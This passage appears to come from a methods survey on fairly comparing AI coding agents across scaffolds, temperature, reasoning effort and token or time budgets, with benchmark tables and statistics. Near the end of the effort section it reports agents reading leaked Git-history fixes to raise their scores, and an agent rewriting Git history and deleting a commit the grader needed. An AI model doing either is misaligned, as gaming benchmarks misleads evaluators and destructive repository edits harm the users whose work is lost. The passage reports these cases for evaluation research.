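Setting the temperature to 0 made no clear difference to Devstral-2's score, as its recommended temperature is already close to 0. It lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11.0 points in nano-agent and 15.2 in R2E-Gym, far more than chance could explain.

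Temperature can change which model scores higher. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview beats Qwen3-32B by 10.5 points when each runs at its recommended temperature, but loses by 3.1 points when both run at 0. Temperature can also change which scaffold scores higher. DeepSWE-preview scores 3.0 points higher in R2E-Gym than in nano-agent at its recommended temperature, but 1.2 points lower at 0, although the smaller gap is less certain.

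Repeatability is the main reason to set the temperature to 0, but these results suggest that doing so gives coding agents very little of it. Some users may still want to run their agents at 0, and a single value is easy to state and check. However, someone comparing scaffolds would usually do better to run the model at its recommended temperature in each scaffold and repeat the runs. When comparing finished products, it makes sense to leave each product's own setting alone.

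### Uneven settings in MT-Sec and SWE-NFI

MT-Sec shows how hard it is to apply one temperature rule to every model and agent. When models ran without a scaffold, Rawal and colleagues used 0 for non-reasoning models and 0.7 for reasoning models, following advice from Qwen's developers. Models that didn't allow a change kept their defaults. For agents, the general rule was to use 0 where possible and the default otherwise. But MT-Sec also describes Aider as running at the temperature Aider recommends. The two descriptions agree only where Aider recommended 0 or the model didn't allow a change.

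For some reasoning models, the temperature may therefore have changed from 0.7 to 0 when they went from running alone to running in an agent. The paper doesn't give GPT-5's temperature in the main comparison. If GPT-5 didn't accept the setting, the temperature control had no effect in that comparison, though this would have been true for all three scaffolds.

In *SWE-NFI*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 188 tasks that involve improving existing Python code without changing what it does, for example by adding documentation or handling errors better. To reduce the effect of chance, they set the temperature to 0 whenever an agent supported it, ran each agent five times on every task and reported the average. They don't list which agents supported the setting.

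Every revision first had to pass checks that the code still did its job. These are the pass rates for five of the eight agents, in percent:

| Agent | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.1 | 71.0 | 69.8 | 70.1 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| Aider, DeepSeek | 66.2 | 69.4 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| Aider, GPT-4.1 | 66.1 | 67.4 | 67.1 | 65.8 | 65.0 | 66.3 |
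| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 62.7 | 68.6 | 63.6 | 64.5 | 64.7 | 64.8 |
| Aider, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2 | 59.4 | 60.2 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 59.1 |

Aider with GPT-4.1 beat Codex on average and in four of the five runs. An evaluator who had made only the second run would have reported the opposite. These rates also leave out empty or unreadable outputs, which Aider produced more often. Counted over all 188 tasks, the two agents both pass about 64%. (They use different models, so this isn't a comparison of the scaffolds.)

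Averaging several runs reduces chance variation, but it doesn't correct for different temperatures. If Aider ran at temperature 0 and Codex at its default, averaging five runs of each would give a more precise estimate of the difference between them, but the comparison would still be uneven.

### Testing the gap between Aider and Codex

On MT-Sec's 792 single-turn tasks, GPT-5 scored 53.0% in Aider and 50.1% in Codex, a gap of 2.9 points. A standard error shows roughly how far such a gap would typically stray from its true value by chance. If the two results are independent, it is:

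√[(0.530 × 0.470 + 0.501 × 0.499) / 792] ≈ 0.025

This is 2.5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 7.8. Codex could easily be the better of the two.

But the results aren't independent, because both agents attempted the same tasks. Some tasks are easy for both and others are hard for both, and neither kind helps to tell the agents apart. A paired calculation removes this shared difficulty. It gives a task +1 if only Aider solved it, −1 if only Codex did and 0 if they had the same outcome. The average is still 2.9 points. If d is the share of tasks with different outcomes, the standard error is:

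√[(d − 0.029²) / 792]

With d at 20%, this comes to about 1.6 points. That 20% is an assumption, since finding the real figure requires task-level results and the paper gives only totals. The table shows how much depends on it:

| Tasks decided differently (assumed) | Standard error | 95% interval for Aider's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.7 to 5.1 |
| 20% | 1.6 points | −0.2 to 6.0 |
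| 30% | 1.9 points | −0.9 to 6.7 |
| 50% | 2.5 points | −2.0 to 7.8 |

Two agents with these scores would disagree on half the tasks if their successes were unrelated, so the last row matches the independent calculation. Aider's lead would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the two agents disagreed on fewer than about 17% of the tasks.

A disagreement rate near 20% is plausible. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring entries near the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard typically disagreed on 61 of 500 tasks, or 12%. Those agents solve 70% to 79% of the tasks, so they can disagree on fewer tasks than two agents that each solve about 50%.

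With task-level results, an evaluator could also use McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the agents disagree. At 20%, Aider alone might have solved 91 tasks and Codex alone 68. If those 159 tasks were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time. A much smaller set can be enough to show a difference if the split is lopsided. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), two methods disagree on nine of 20 problems and one of them wins eight, a split with about a 4% chance of being at least that uneven.

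Even the paired calculation probably makes Aider's lead look more certain than it is. Aider and Codex had the highest and lowest scores of the three scaffolds, and the largest of several gaps tends to be partly luck. Each BaxBench application also appears in 14 frameworks, so an agent that misunderstands the application may fail up to 14 tasks for the same reason. A more careful analysis would group those tasks by application.

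### More runs or more tasks

Running each agent several times on the same tasks gives a better estimate of its average performance on them, but the tasks may still happen to suit one agent. Adding tasks reduces both sources of uncertainty, because each new task adds another run as well as a different problem.

For N tasks with K runs each, the variance of the average gap is:

V(tasks) / N + V(runs) / (N × K)

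V(tasks) measures how much the true gap between the agents varies from task to task, and V(runs) measures the chance variation when the agents repeat a task. More runs per task reduce only the contribution from V(runs).

Suppose the two parts are equal in the MT-Sec example, with 20% of tasks decided differently. That split is also an assumption. The standard errors would be:

| Design | Attempts per agent | Standard error |
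|---|---|---|
| 792 tasks, one run | 792 | 1.6 points |
| 792 tasks, five runs | 3,960 | 1.2 points |
| 1,584 tasks, one run | 1,584 | 1.1 points |

Doubling the number of tasks reduces uncertainty as much as repeating the original ones without limit, and it takes far fewer attempts than running the original ones five times. But writing new tasks with reliable tests takes a lot of work, while repeats need only computing time. An evaluator who runs each task once would need about 1,860 tasks, more than twice as many as MT-Sec has, for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2.9 points.

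The requirement is different for a comparison limited to a fixed set of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, when scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine runs of each agent and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. By the same formula, a 2.9-point difference takes five. MT-Sec appears to have run each agent once, apart from the cases it reran.

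Ranking coding agents reliably on a single task can take a very large number of runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) tested three scaffolds, each with two models, on improving a program that predicts flight delays, and ran every pairing 52 times. The typical variation within one pairing was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ranking the pairings reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, and the ranking would still apply only to that task.

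Benchmarks are starting to require repeated runs. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five attempts at each task. Evaluators should average the attempts at each task before comparing agents, because treating five attempts at 792 tasks as 3,960 separate tasks would make the standard error far too small.

Borrowing a standard deviation from another study is also risky. *EvoWeb* (2026) ran its closed-source models three times each in OpenHands. Claude Fable 5's grade varied by only 0.004 between runs, while Claude Opus 4.8's varied by about 0.025. A gap large enough to be meaningful for one model could therefore be noise for another.

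Repeated runs also show how reliable an agent is. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on tasks such as scheduling and planning. On the 32 easy tasks, the average pass rate was 39.6%, and the agent solved 18 at least once but only seven every time. A user who can check the answers and try again may care most about the 18, while the average and the seven are more useful to someone who must rely on a single attempt.

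## Setting reasoning effort equally

If one agent's model reasons far longer than another's, repeating the runs won't correct for it. Most leading models now write out reasoning, often hidden from the user, before they answer or call a tool. Providers let users adjust the amount with a reasoning effort setting. The same setting can produce very different amounts of reasoning in different scaffolds, so an evaluator who uses one setting for all of them may still not be comparing them equally.

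### Effort labels and token caps

Providers offer two kinds of control over reasoning effort. An effort label, such as "low" or "high", sets roughly how thoroughly the model reasons, but the amount of reasoning still varies with the task. A token cap limits how much the model can reason in one call.

Labels are now the more common control. *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models accept labels from "none" to "max" and that Google's Gemini models accept a "thinking level". But the labels don't share a scale. GPT-5 has four levels (minimal, low, medium and high), according to *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026), so its "low" is the second lowest. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) says the model's public labels "low", "high" and "max" stand for 50, 75 and 100 on an internal scale from 1 to 100, so its "low" is the middle of the scale.

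DeepSeek trained the model to follow this scale by putting the number at the start of the system prompt and penalising long reasoning. The penalty for one response is:

min{C, k(b) × ℓ / L}, where k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b_min) / τ)

Here b is the effort number, b_min is the lowest effort number used in training, ℓ is the count of reasoning tokens, L is a reference length and C is the largest penalty allowed. The constant k₀ sets how strict the penalty is, and τ sets how quickly it weakens as b rises. Raising b by τ cuts the penalty per token to about 37% of its previous value. The model therefore learned to reason more briefly at low effort numbers, but the effort number doesn't determine how many tokens it writes on a given task.

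Other developers control reasoning effort differently. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, note that Qwen3 enforces a cap by interrupting the reasoning, while Kimi K3's training penalised runs that exceeded a token budget for the whole problem, including the text of tool calls. A "high" setting may therefore differ greatly between models.

### How a setting reaches the model, or doesn't

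The evaluator gives the reasoning effort setting to the scaffold, which should include it in every request. A translation library may then convert the request into the form the provider expects. Any of these steps can drop or change the setting.

**The scaffold may have its own default.** In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) captured the requests sent by DeepSeek Harness, a scaffold from DeepSeek. The configuration they tested turned on heavy reasoning for every ordinary request. Omitting the setting also makes a difference at the provider's end. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5 five times on each of 30 competition maths problems. Asking for "high" effort cost about one cent more per call than omitting the setting. The effect of omitting it varies between models, even from the same provider.

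**An effort setting may be changed or lost before it reaches the model.** DeepSeek Harness added a reasoning field that stopped the translation library from converting the effort setting for Anthropic's API, so Weinberger and Hozez wrote a small program to remove the field. In the same experiment, their "xhigh" setting became "high". They also found that changing the effort had no reliable effect on the output of seven open-weight models hosted by Together AI. Sun and colleagues, several of whom work at Together AI, later used the same host and saw clear effects. One of the models, Inkling, scored 77.7% at low effort and 94.3% at max on a set of maths problems. The host may have changed something between the two studies, or the earlier tests may have been too noisy to show an effect.

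Helper models may have separate effort settings, so setting the main model's effort may leave the helper models in Aider and Codex at their defaults.

**A scaffold may discard the model's reasoning after each call.** If one scaffold resends the earlier reasoning with each call and another resends only the messages and tool results, the second may make the model work out the same plan again. Two scaffolds with identical settings can therefore differ in how much useful reasoning the model has available at step 50.

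When a provider replaces the model behind a name, the amount of reasoning can change. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) describes rerunning 20 prompts through DeepSeek's API with the same settings after such a switch. On every problem, the reasoning was only a fifth to a quarter as long as before.

Evaluators can catch most of these problems by capturing the requests and checking that the output changes with the effort level. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) used captured requests to confirm that all five effort levels produced different ones. When Weinberger and Hozez checked Claude Code, going from low to xhigh raised Claude Sonnet 5's output from 5,253 to 35,113 tokens and Claude Opus 5's from 9,040 to 21,719.

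### Four meanings of "equal reasoning"

Even if every setting arrives intact, "equal reasoning" could mean the same label, the same cap, the same number of reasoning tokens used or the same cost. These usually conflict. In this invented example, one model runs in two scaffolds at the same label, with a cap of 4,000 reasoning tokens per call. Input costs $1 per million tokens and reasoning costs $10 per million:

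| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 10 | 100 |
| Reasoning tokens allowed in total | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| Reasoning tokens used | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Input tokens, including resent context | 200,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Cost | $0.40 | $3.30 |

With the same label and cap, Y can use up to ten times as much reasoning as X because it makes ten times as many calls. It uses only 1.5 times as much but costs about eight times as much, mainly because it resends the context so often. To match X's cost, Y would have to stop after about 12 average calls.

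Real agents show similar gaps. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), a game development benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran at maximum effort in both Claude Code and Codex. It succeeded on 18 of 47 tasks in each, but averaged 203,600 output tokens per task in Claude Code and 112,800 in Codex.

Lower reasoning effort can cost more. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna, a small OpenAI model, solved at every effort level, Sun and colleagues found that it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. It cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off as at low effort.

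Using the same effort label is the most practical way to compare scaffolds that run the same model, as long as the evaluator also reports tokens and cost. The number of model calls is part of a scaffold's design, so forcing the totals to match would remove some of what the comparison is meant to measure. Labels and token counts are not comparable enough across different models to be worth equalising, so cost is the better common measure there.

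### MT-Sec's rule: "low" or 4,000 tokens

In MT-Sec, Rawal and colleagues set reasoning models to "low" where a label was available and to 4,000 tokens where the model needed a number. This treats the two settings as roughly equivalent, but they can allow very different amounts of reasoning. On 25 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Weinberger and Hozez found that Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort used about 4,000 reasoning tokens per task, spread over about 35 turns. A cap of 4,000 tokens per call would have allowed about 140,000 over the same turns. On easy tasks, the model did almost no reasoning at low effort. Sonnet 5 is newer than the models in MT-Sec, so these figures show that the two settings can differ, but not how much they differed in MT-Sec.

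The rule makes comparisons between MT-Sec's models less certain. For example, Claude Opus 4, which took a token budget, averaged 40.0% over several turns, and GPT-5, which took a label, averaged 39.7%. A different cap could easily reverse that order.

The comparison of Aider, Codex and OpenHands doesn't have this problem, because all three ran GPT-5 at "low". But they could still make different numbers of calls. A model without a scaffold answers an MT-Sec conversation in three calls, so a cap of 4,000 reasoning tokens per call allows 12,000 in total. Aider can make up to four calls per turn, counting its three default retries, so the same cap allows up to 48,000. Matching the setting therefore didn't guarantee that GPT-5 did the same amount of reasoning in each scaffold as in the others or on its own.

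### What happens when only the effort changes

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a 2025 project that tested agents on many benchmarks, found that higher effort reduced accuracy in most of its runs. Sun and colleagues cite this result but get a different one with newer models. They held the tasks, prompts and scaffold fixed and changed only the effort. These are the shares of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks that each model solved in Terminus-2, a scaffold that types into a terminal, in percent:

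| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Highest tested (xhigh or max) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 60.7 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.3 | 57.3 | 64.0 | 70.8 | 75.3 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 77.5 | – | 80.9 | 73.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.4 | – | – | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2 | 56.2 | – | 64.0 | 69.7 |
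| Inkling | 42.7 | 31.5 | 29.2 | 36.0 | 37.1 |

Six of the eight models did better at the highest reasoning level than at their lowest, and only Kimi K3 did worse. On 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks with the leaked answers removed, five improved, two got worse and one stayed the same. Each model attempted each task once per level, so many of these differences could be chance. Setting reasoning to "none" doesn't always give the worst results, since Sonnet 5 did as well without reasoning as at xhigh, and much better than at low.

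The same study includes stronger evidence from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks with four published runs per task at each level. All the models ran in mini-swe-agent. The success rates below allow one retry after a failure, and the costs are averages per task, including any retry:

| Model | Success at low | Success at xhigh | Cost at low | Cost at xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6% | 79.9% | $1.69 | $6.04 |
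| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7% | 72.0% | $0.61 | $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8% | 70.6% | $0.03 | $0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% | 64.2% | $3.81 | $17.61 |

Sonnet 5 beats luna here by 41.0 points at low effort but loses by 6.4 at xhigh. An evaluator who set both models to the same effort label would therefore rank them differently depending on which label they chose.

Weinberger and Hozez found a less favourable trade-off when they tested two Claude models in Claude Code on the 25 hard SWE-bench tasks:

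| Model and effort | Tasks solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 17 | $0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 18 | $1.89 |
| Claude Opus 5, xhigh | 16 | $3.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 12 | $1.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 19 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, xhigh | 17 | $3.00 |

Xhigh effort added 12,000 to 16,000 reasoning tokens and 23 to 30 turns per task compared with low effort. Sonnet 5 probably benefited from going from low to high, since it solved seven more tasks and still solved every task it had solved at low. Opus 5 showed no sign of improvement. However, with only 25 tasks, the study could miss a moderate effect. Results also differed between effort levels on ten tasks, but six of those were solved at both levels in a second run.

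Higher effort also changes what agents do. Sun and colleagues found that agents spent more steps checking their work, which didn't always help. On a repository cleanup task, GLM-5.2 passed at lower effort but failed at maximum effort, where it checked more but also rewrote the Git history and removed a commit the grader needed.

At higher reasoning effort, the agents also looked for existing answers more often. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, where the Git history contained the fix, GPT-5.6-sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After the researchers removed the old history and restricted network access, it scored 59.1% at both levels. Without those restrictions, an evaluator would have credited the whole 15.9-point gain to better reasoning.

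### Mixed effort levels in SWE-Bench Pro V2

Published results often combine several effort levels. The main results table in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* is a current example. Here are its 11 systems, regrouped by scaffold, with the percentage of tasks solved in the full set of 642 and in a harder subset of 51:

| Scaffold | Model | Effort | Full set | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | xhigh | 99.4 | 98.0 |
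| Claude Code | Claude Fable 5.1 | high | 99.1 | 92.2 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | xhigh | 93.2 | 88.2 |
| Codex | GPT-6-Astra | high | 96.9 | 90.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6-Sol | xhigh | 95.5 | 82.4 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6-Terra | xhigh | 92.4 | 86.3 |
| mini-swe-agent | Kimi K3 | max | 97.5 | 88.2 |
| mini-swe-agent | GLM-5.3 | max | 95.6 | 84.3 |
| mini-swe-agent | Gemini 3.8 Flash | high | 94.9 | 58.8 |
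| mini-swe-agent | Inkling | xhigh | 89.9 | 56.9 |
| mini-swe-agent | Claude Haiku 5.5 | high | 87.2 | 52.9 |

The 11 systems form 55 pairs, but only four pairs share both a scaffold and an effort label. In two of those, Kimi K3 with GLM-5.3 and Gemini with Haiku, the models come from different companies, so the same label may not mean the same effort. The cleanest comparisons of models are therefore Opus 5 with Sonnet 5 and Sol with Terra.

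Fable 5.1 solved three fewer hard tasks than Opus 5. The cause might be the model, its lower effort setting or chance, and the table isn't enough to tell these apart. In Sun and colleagues' Terminal-Bench results, moving from high to xhigh effort changed a model's score by between −3.4 and +7.9 points. Neighbouring systems in the V2 ranking are at most 2.7 points apart on the full set, so effort could affect their order, though it probably matters less there because many scores are close to 100%.

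The level names are also inconsistent. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* gives Inkling's highest setting as "xhigh", while Sun and colleagues list "max" for the model but not "xhigh". GLM-5.3 is labelled "max" in the main table and "thinking" in the scaffold comparison, but its mini-swe-agent score is 95.6% in both.

### Whether effort changes the ranking of scaffolds

Reasoning effort can clearly change how models rank, but there is much less evidence on whether it changes how scaffolds rank. A direct test would run one model in several scaffolds at several effort levels, on tasks hard enough for the scores to differ.

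Weinberger and Hozez tested a program that adjusts Sonnet 5's effort to suit the task. It reduced the average cost per run by about 75% in DeepSeek Harness, from $0.275 to $0.070, but by only about 19% in Claude Code. The saving was larger in DeepSeek Harness mainly because it uses a lot of effort by default, so the choice of effort level can change which scaffold looks more expensive. We can't tell from this test whether effort also changes the ranking by score, because the five tasks were easy enough for the agent to solve them in all 15 runs with and without the program. The researchers propose repeating their 25 hard tasks in DeepSeek Harness at low, high and xhigh effort, which would be a much better test.

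*SWE-Bench Pro V2* compared three scaffolds only at each model's highest effort setting. Kimi K3 scored 96.0% in Pi, using 1.3 million tokens per solved task, and 97.5% in mini-swe-agent, using 2.6 million. The gap might differ at low effort.

Raising reasoning effort could plausibly narrow or widen the differences between scaffolds. At low effort, a scaffold that prompts the model to plan and test could make up for some of the missing reasoning, and this advantage might shrink as effort rises. But higher effort also makes runs longer, which puts more strain on compaction and could widen the gap between scaffolds that handle it well and those that don't.

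### Choosing one level or several

Running every agent at the same low effort is cheap and leaves more failures for a good scaffold to prevent. It also makes time limits less likely to decide the result, since all six timeouts in Weinberger and Hozez's test happened at high or xhigh effort. But the model may fail almost every task. At low effort, luna solved 2.8% of DeepSWE tasks, a rate at which even large differences between scaffolds would be hard to see.

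Setting all agents to the same high effort better shows what they can do on difficult work, but it costs several times as much, and scores may reach the top of the scale. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Claude Opus 5 got full marks on two tasks at all five effort levels, so those tasks couldn't have shown whether more effort helped. On one of them, the highest level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest.

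Running several effort levels gives a curve of score against cost, which is more informative than a single setting. In Weinberger and Hozez's results, Sonnet 5 solved one more task than Opus 5 when both ran at "high" and five fewer when both ran at "low". The curve also shows that Opus 5 at low effort solved nearly as many tasks as Sonnet 5 at high, for about a third of the cost per solved task. The same plot for two scaffolds would show whether one is better at every cost or only at some.

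Testing at several effort levels takes many more runs. Three scaffolds at three levels on MT-Sec's 792 single-turn tasks would take 7,128 runs, compared with 2,376 at one level. Sun and colleagues had to limit SWE-Bench Pro to 44 tasks and leave out "max" for the commercial models because of the expense. A reasonable compromise is to run every task at one level, preferably the one users normally get, and a random sample at a lower and a higher level. If the scaffolds' ranking in the sample changes between levels by more than chance would explain, the evaluator needs to run every task at every level.

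## Limits on turns, tokens, time and context

A run budget limits the whole attempt at a task, usually by capping turns, tokens, minutes or dollars, while reasoning effort affects how much a model reasons within a call. Benchmarks need some limit because an agent that can't solve a task may keep trying for hours. But the same limit can be ample for one scaffold and stop another halfway through, because scaffolds count turns and tokens differently and work at different speeds.

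### What one turn contains

In Codex, a turn runs from the user's message to the model's final reply, and Bolin notes that it can include hundreds of tool calls. Many other scaffolds count a new turn each time the model acts. A limit of 40 turns would be tight in those scaffolds but would have almost no effect in Codex.

A single action can take several model calls. METR, an organisation that measures how well AI agents handle long tasks, has a scaffold called Triframe. Before each action, Triframe makes one call to get advice, several to propose actions and several more to rate the proposals. Claude Code can start helper agents to search the code or plan, and a counter that covers only the main agent will leave out their work.

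Counting model calls is more consistent. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* limited every scaffold it tested to 500 calls per run. Calls still vary in size, since one may produce a short command and another a whole file.

A tight limit can make a scaffold look harmful. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested SWE-agent-LM, a 32-billion-parameter model, on writing missing methods in Django. The model scored 66.57 with no scaffold. In the SWE-agent scaffold, it scored 39.62 with a limit of ten steps and 63.51 with a limit of 75, so the ten-step limit caused most of the 27-point drop.

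### How resent text adds up

Resending the history with every call quickly adds up. If the first call has F tokens of input and each later call adds a tokens, the total input over n calls is:

nF + a × n(n − 1) / 2

The second term grows roughly with the square of n. With invented values of 10,000 for F and 1,000 for a, the totals are:

| Model calls | Input to the last call | Total input over all calls |
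|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19,000 | 145,000 |
| 20 | 29,000 | 390,000 |
| 40 | 49,000 | 1,180,000 |
| 80 | 89,000 | 3,960,000 |

Going from 40 calls to 80 multiplies the total input by 3.4. The last call's input contains all the distinct text the model has read, so after 40 calls a count that includes resent text is 24 times as high as one that excludes it.

Providers charge less for resent text because they can cache it, reusing the work they did on it before. Caching works only if the start of the new request exactly matches the old one, so changing the list of tools partway through a run can make the next call much more expensive. In the Codex sessions of *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026), 94.1% of the input came from the cache. The agents processed about 186 million tokens, of which 13 million were new.

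Some studies weight tokens by price, but they use different weights. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* counts a cached token as half a fresh input token, while *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) counts it as a tenth of one. With 94.1% of the input cached, a million input tokens would count as about 530,000 fresh ones under the first rule and 153,000 under the second.

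Others, including *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), use output tokens as their main measure, which avoids the problem of resent text. But output tokens alone can leave out most of the cost. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in OpenHands in detail and found that cached input was the largest cost at every stage of the work, despite its low price per token.

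The same token limit also affects models differently. On the same SWE-bench Verified tasks, Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 each used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5. Usage also varies by chance between runs of the same model on the same task. Across four runs, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times the lowest. A limit close to an agent's normal usage will therefore stop some runs of a task and not others.

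### Three scaffolds and a 40-fold token gap

Vats and Golev report an extreme difference in token use among three scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, which they gave a largely shared system prompt. They ran each scaffold with two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, on 50 of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench Pro. Each combination attempted each task once, with a limit of 900 seconds. Goose and OpenHands also had a limit of 40 turns, but the test software could not set one for OpenCode.

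The last column of this table is calculated from their other figures:

| Scaffold and model | Pass rate | Reported tokens per solved task | Average turns | Implied tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose, Qwen | 48% | 28,142 | 18.0 | 750 |
| Goose, MiniMax | 38% | 36,950 | 25.3 | 560 |
| OpenHands, Qwen | 50% | 841,201 | 26.0 | 16,200 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax | 46% | 843,286 | 24.2 | 16,000 |
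| OpenCode, Qwen | 50% | 1,147,740 | 21.7 | 26,400 |
| OpenCode, MiniMax | 46% | 1,546,977 | 27.5 | 25,900 |

With the same model, the scaffolds' pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points. The 8-point gap is only four tasks, and the 95% interval for the difference between Goose and OpenCode just reaches zero. OpenCode had no turn limit, but this probably made little difference, since 88% of its Qwen runs and 71% of its MiniMax runs stayed below 40 turns.

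Goose's token figures are too low to be believable, so the apparent result that OpenCode uses about 40 times as many tokens per solved task is unreliable. This measure divides the tokens from all 50 runs, including failures, by the number of tasks solved. Goose solved 24 tasks with Qwen, which implies a total of about 675,000 tokens, or 13,500 per run. At 18 turns per run, that is about 750 tokens per turn.

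Each call has to include the instructions, tool descriptions, task and history, which normally take thousands of tokens. In the blog post *What Codex Actually Sends to the Model*, 0xkato estimated that Codex's first request contained 9,435 tokens when the user had typed only 16 characters. In one of Vats and Golev's example runs, Goose reported 16,800 tokens for ten turns, an average of 1,680 per turn, which seems too low to include all of this. OpenHands reported 272,000 tokens for 18 turns on another task.

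The most likely explanation is that Goose's counter leaves out input that is resent with each call, perhaps by recording only the size of the last call. If the context in a typical Qwen run grew steadily from 5,000 to 13,500 tokens over 18 calls, the full total would be about 166,500 tokens per run, or 347,000 per solved task, and OpenCode would use 3.3 times as many tokens as Goose. The starting size is a guess, but anything from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens gives a ratio of roughly 2.5 to 4.

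The other two totals may be too high. Vats and Golev add up prompt, completion and cached tokens, but some providers already include cached tokens in the prompt count. If that happened here, the totals count those tokens twice. The paper's confidence intervals don't account for either problem, because a counting error affects every run in the same way.

Vats and Golev link the gap partly to turns in which the agent neither changed a file nor ran a new command. OpenCode averaged about two such turns per task, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for Goose. Two turns out of more than 20 would account for only about a tenth of OpenCode's tokens.

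Comparisons with more consistent counting show smaller gaps. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* sent every request through the same gateway and applied the same price weights. A DeepSeek model used the equivalent of 1.69 million tokens per task in Claude Code and 0.35 million in OpenCode, a 4.8-fold difference. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million tokens per solved task in all three scaffolds, although Kimi K3's use doubled between Pi and mini-swe-agent.

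The number of solved tasks also differs slightly between two of Vats and Golev's tables. Based on the pass rates in one table, Goose solved 24 tasks with Qwen and 19 with MiniMax, but the failure table lists 23 and 17. OpenCode and OpenHands each solved 25 tasks with Qwen in both tables, but with MiniMax the pass rates give 23 for each, while the failure table lists 22 for OpenCode and 21 for OpenHands. This is probably because the failure table sorts runs by error before checking whether they passed, so a run that solved the task and then timed out counts as a timeout.

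The same sorting rule weakens another of the paper's conclusions. Only OpenHands had runs in which the agent declared the task finished but the tests failed, and Vats and Golev conclude from this that a user can trust OpenCode more when it reports success. But a run counts as this kind of failure only if the agent made an explicit "finish" call, so an agent that ends with an ordinary message would never be counted, even if its answer was wrong.

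### Time limits and speed

A time limit favours faster scaffolds. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Benchmarks as Software* by running OpenAI models in both Codex and Terminus-2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. At the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2. When they made the limits 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

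So Codex's lead came mostly from speed, which matters much more to a developer waiting for an answer than to someone who leaves an agent running overnight. Timeouts accounted for over half of all failed runs at the standard limits. The share ranged from 18% in Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code, although these scaffolds ran different models.

A scaffold's other settings can also use up an agent's time. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, mini-swe-agent stopped any command that ran longer than 30 seconds, so agents had to run longer jobs in the background and spent part of their time waiting for them.

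### When equal limits stop one agent more often

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave two scaffolds the same limits on 17 engineering tasks involving finite element analysis, a method for calculating how structures deform under load. The scaffolds were OpenHands and SimpleAgent, a minimal program that lets the model run Python code and submit an answer. Each run could use up to two million tokens, 200 iterations and two hours.

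Each of six models attempted every task five times per scaffold. These are the shares of correct answers, in percent, along with each model's results when it had to answer in a single response:

| Model | Single response | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8 | 85.9 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1 | 57.6 | 56.5 |
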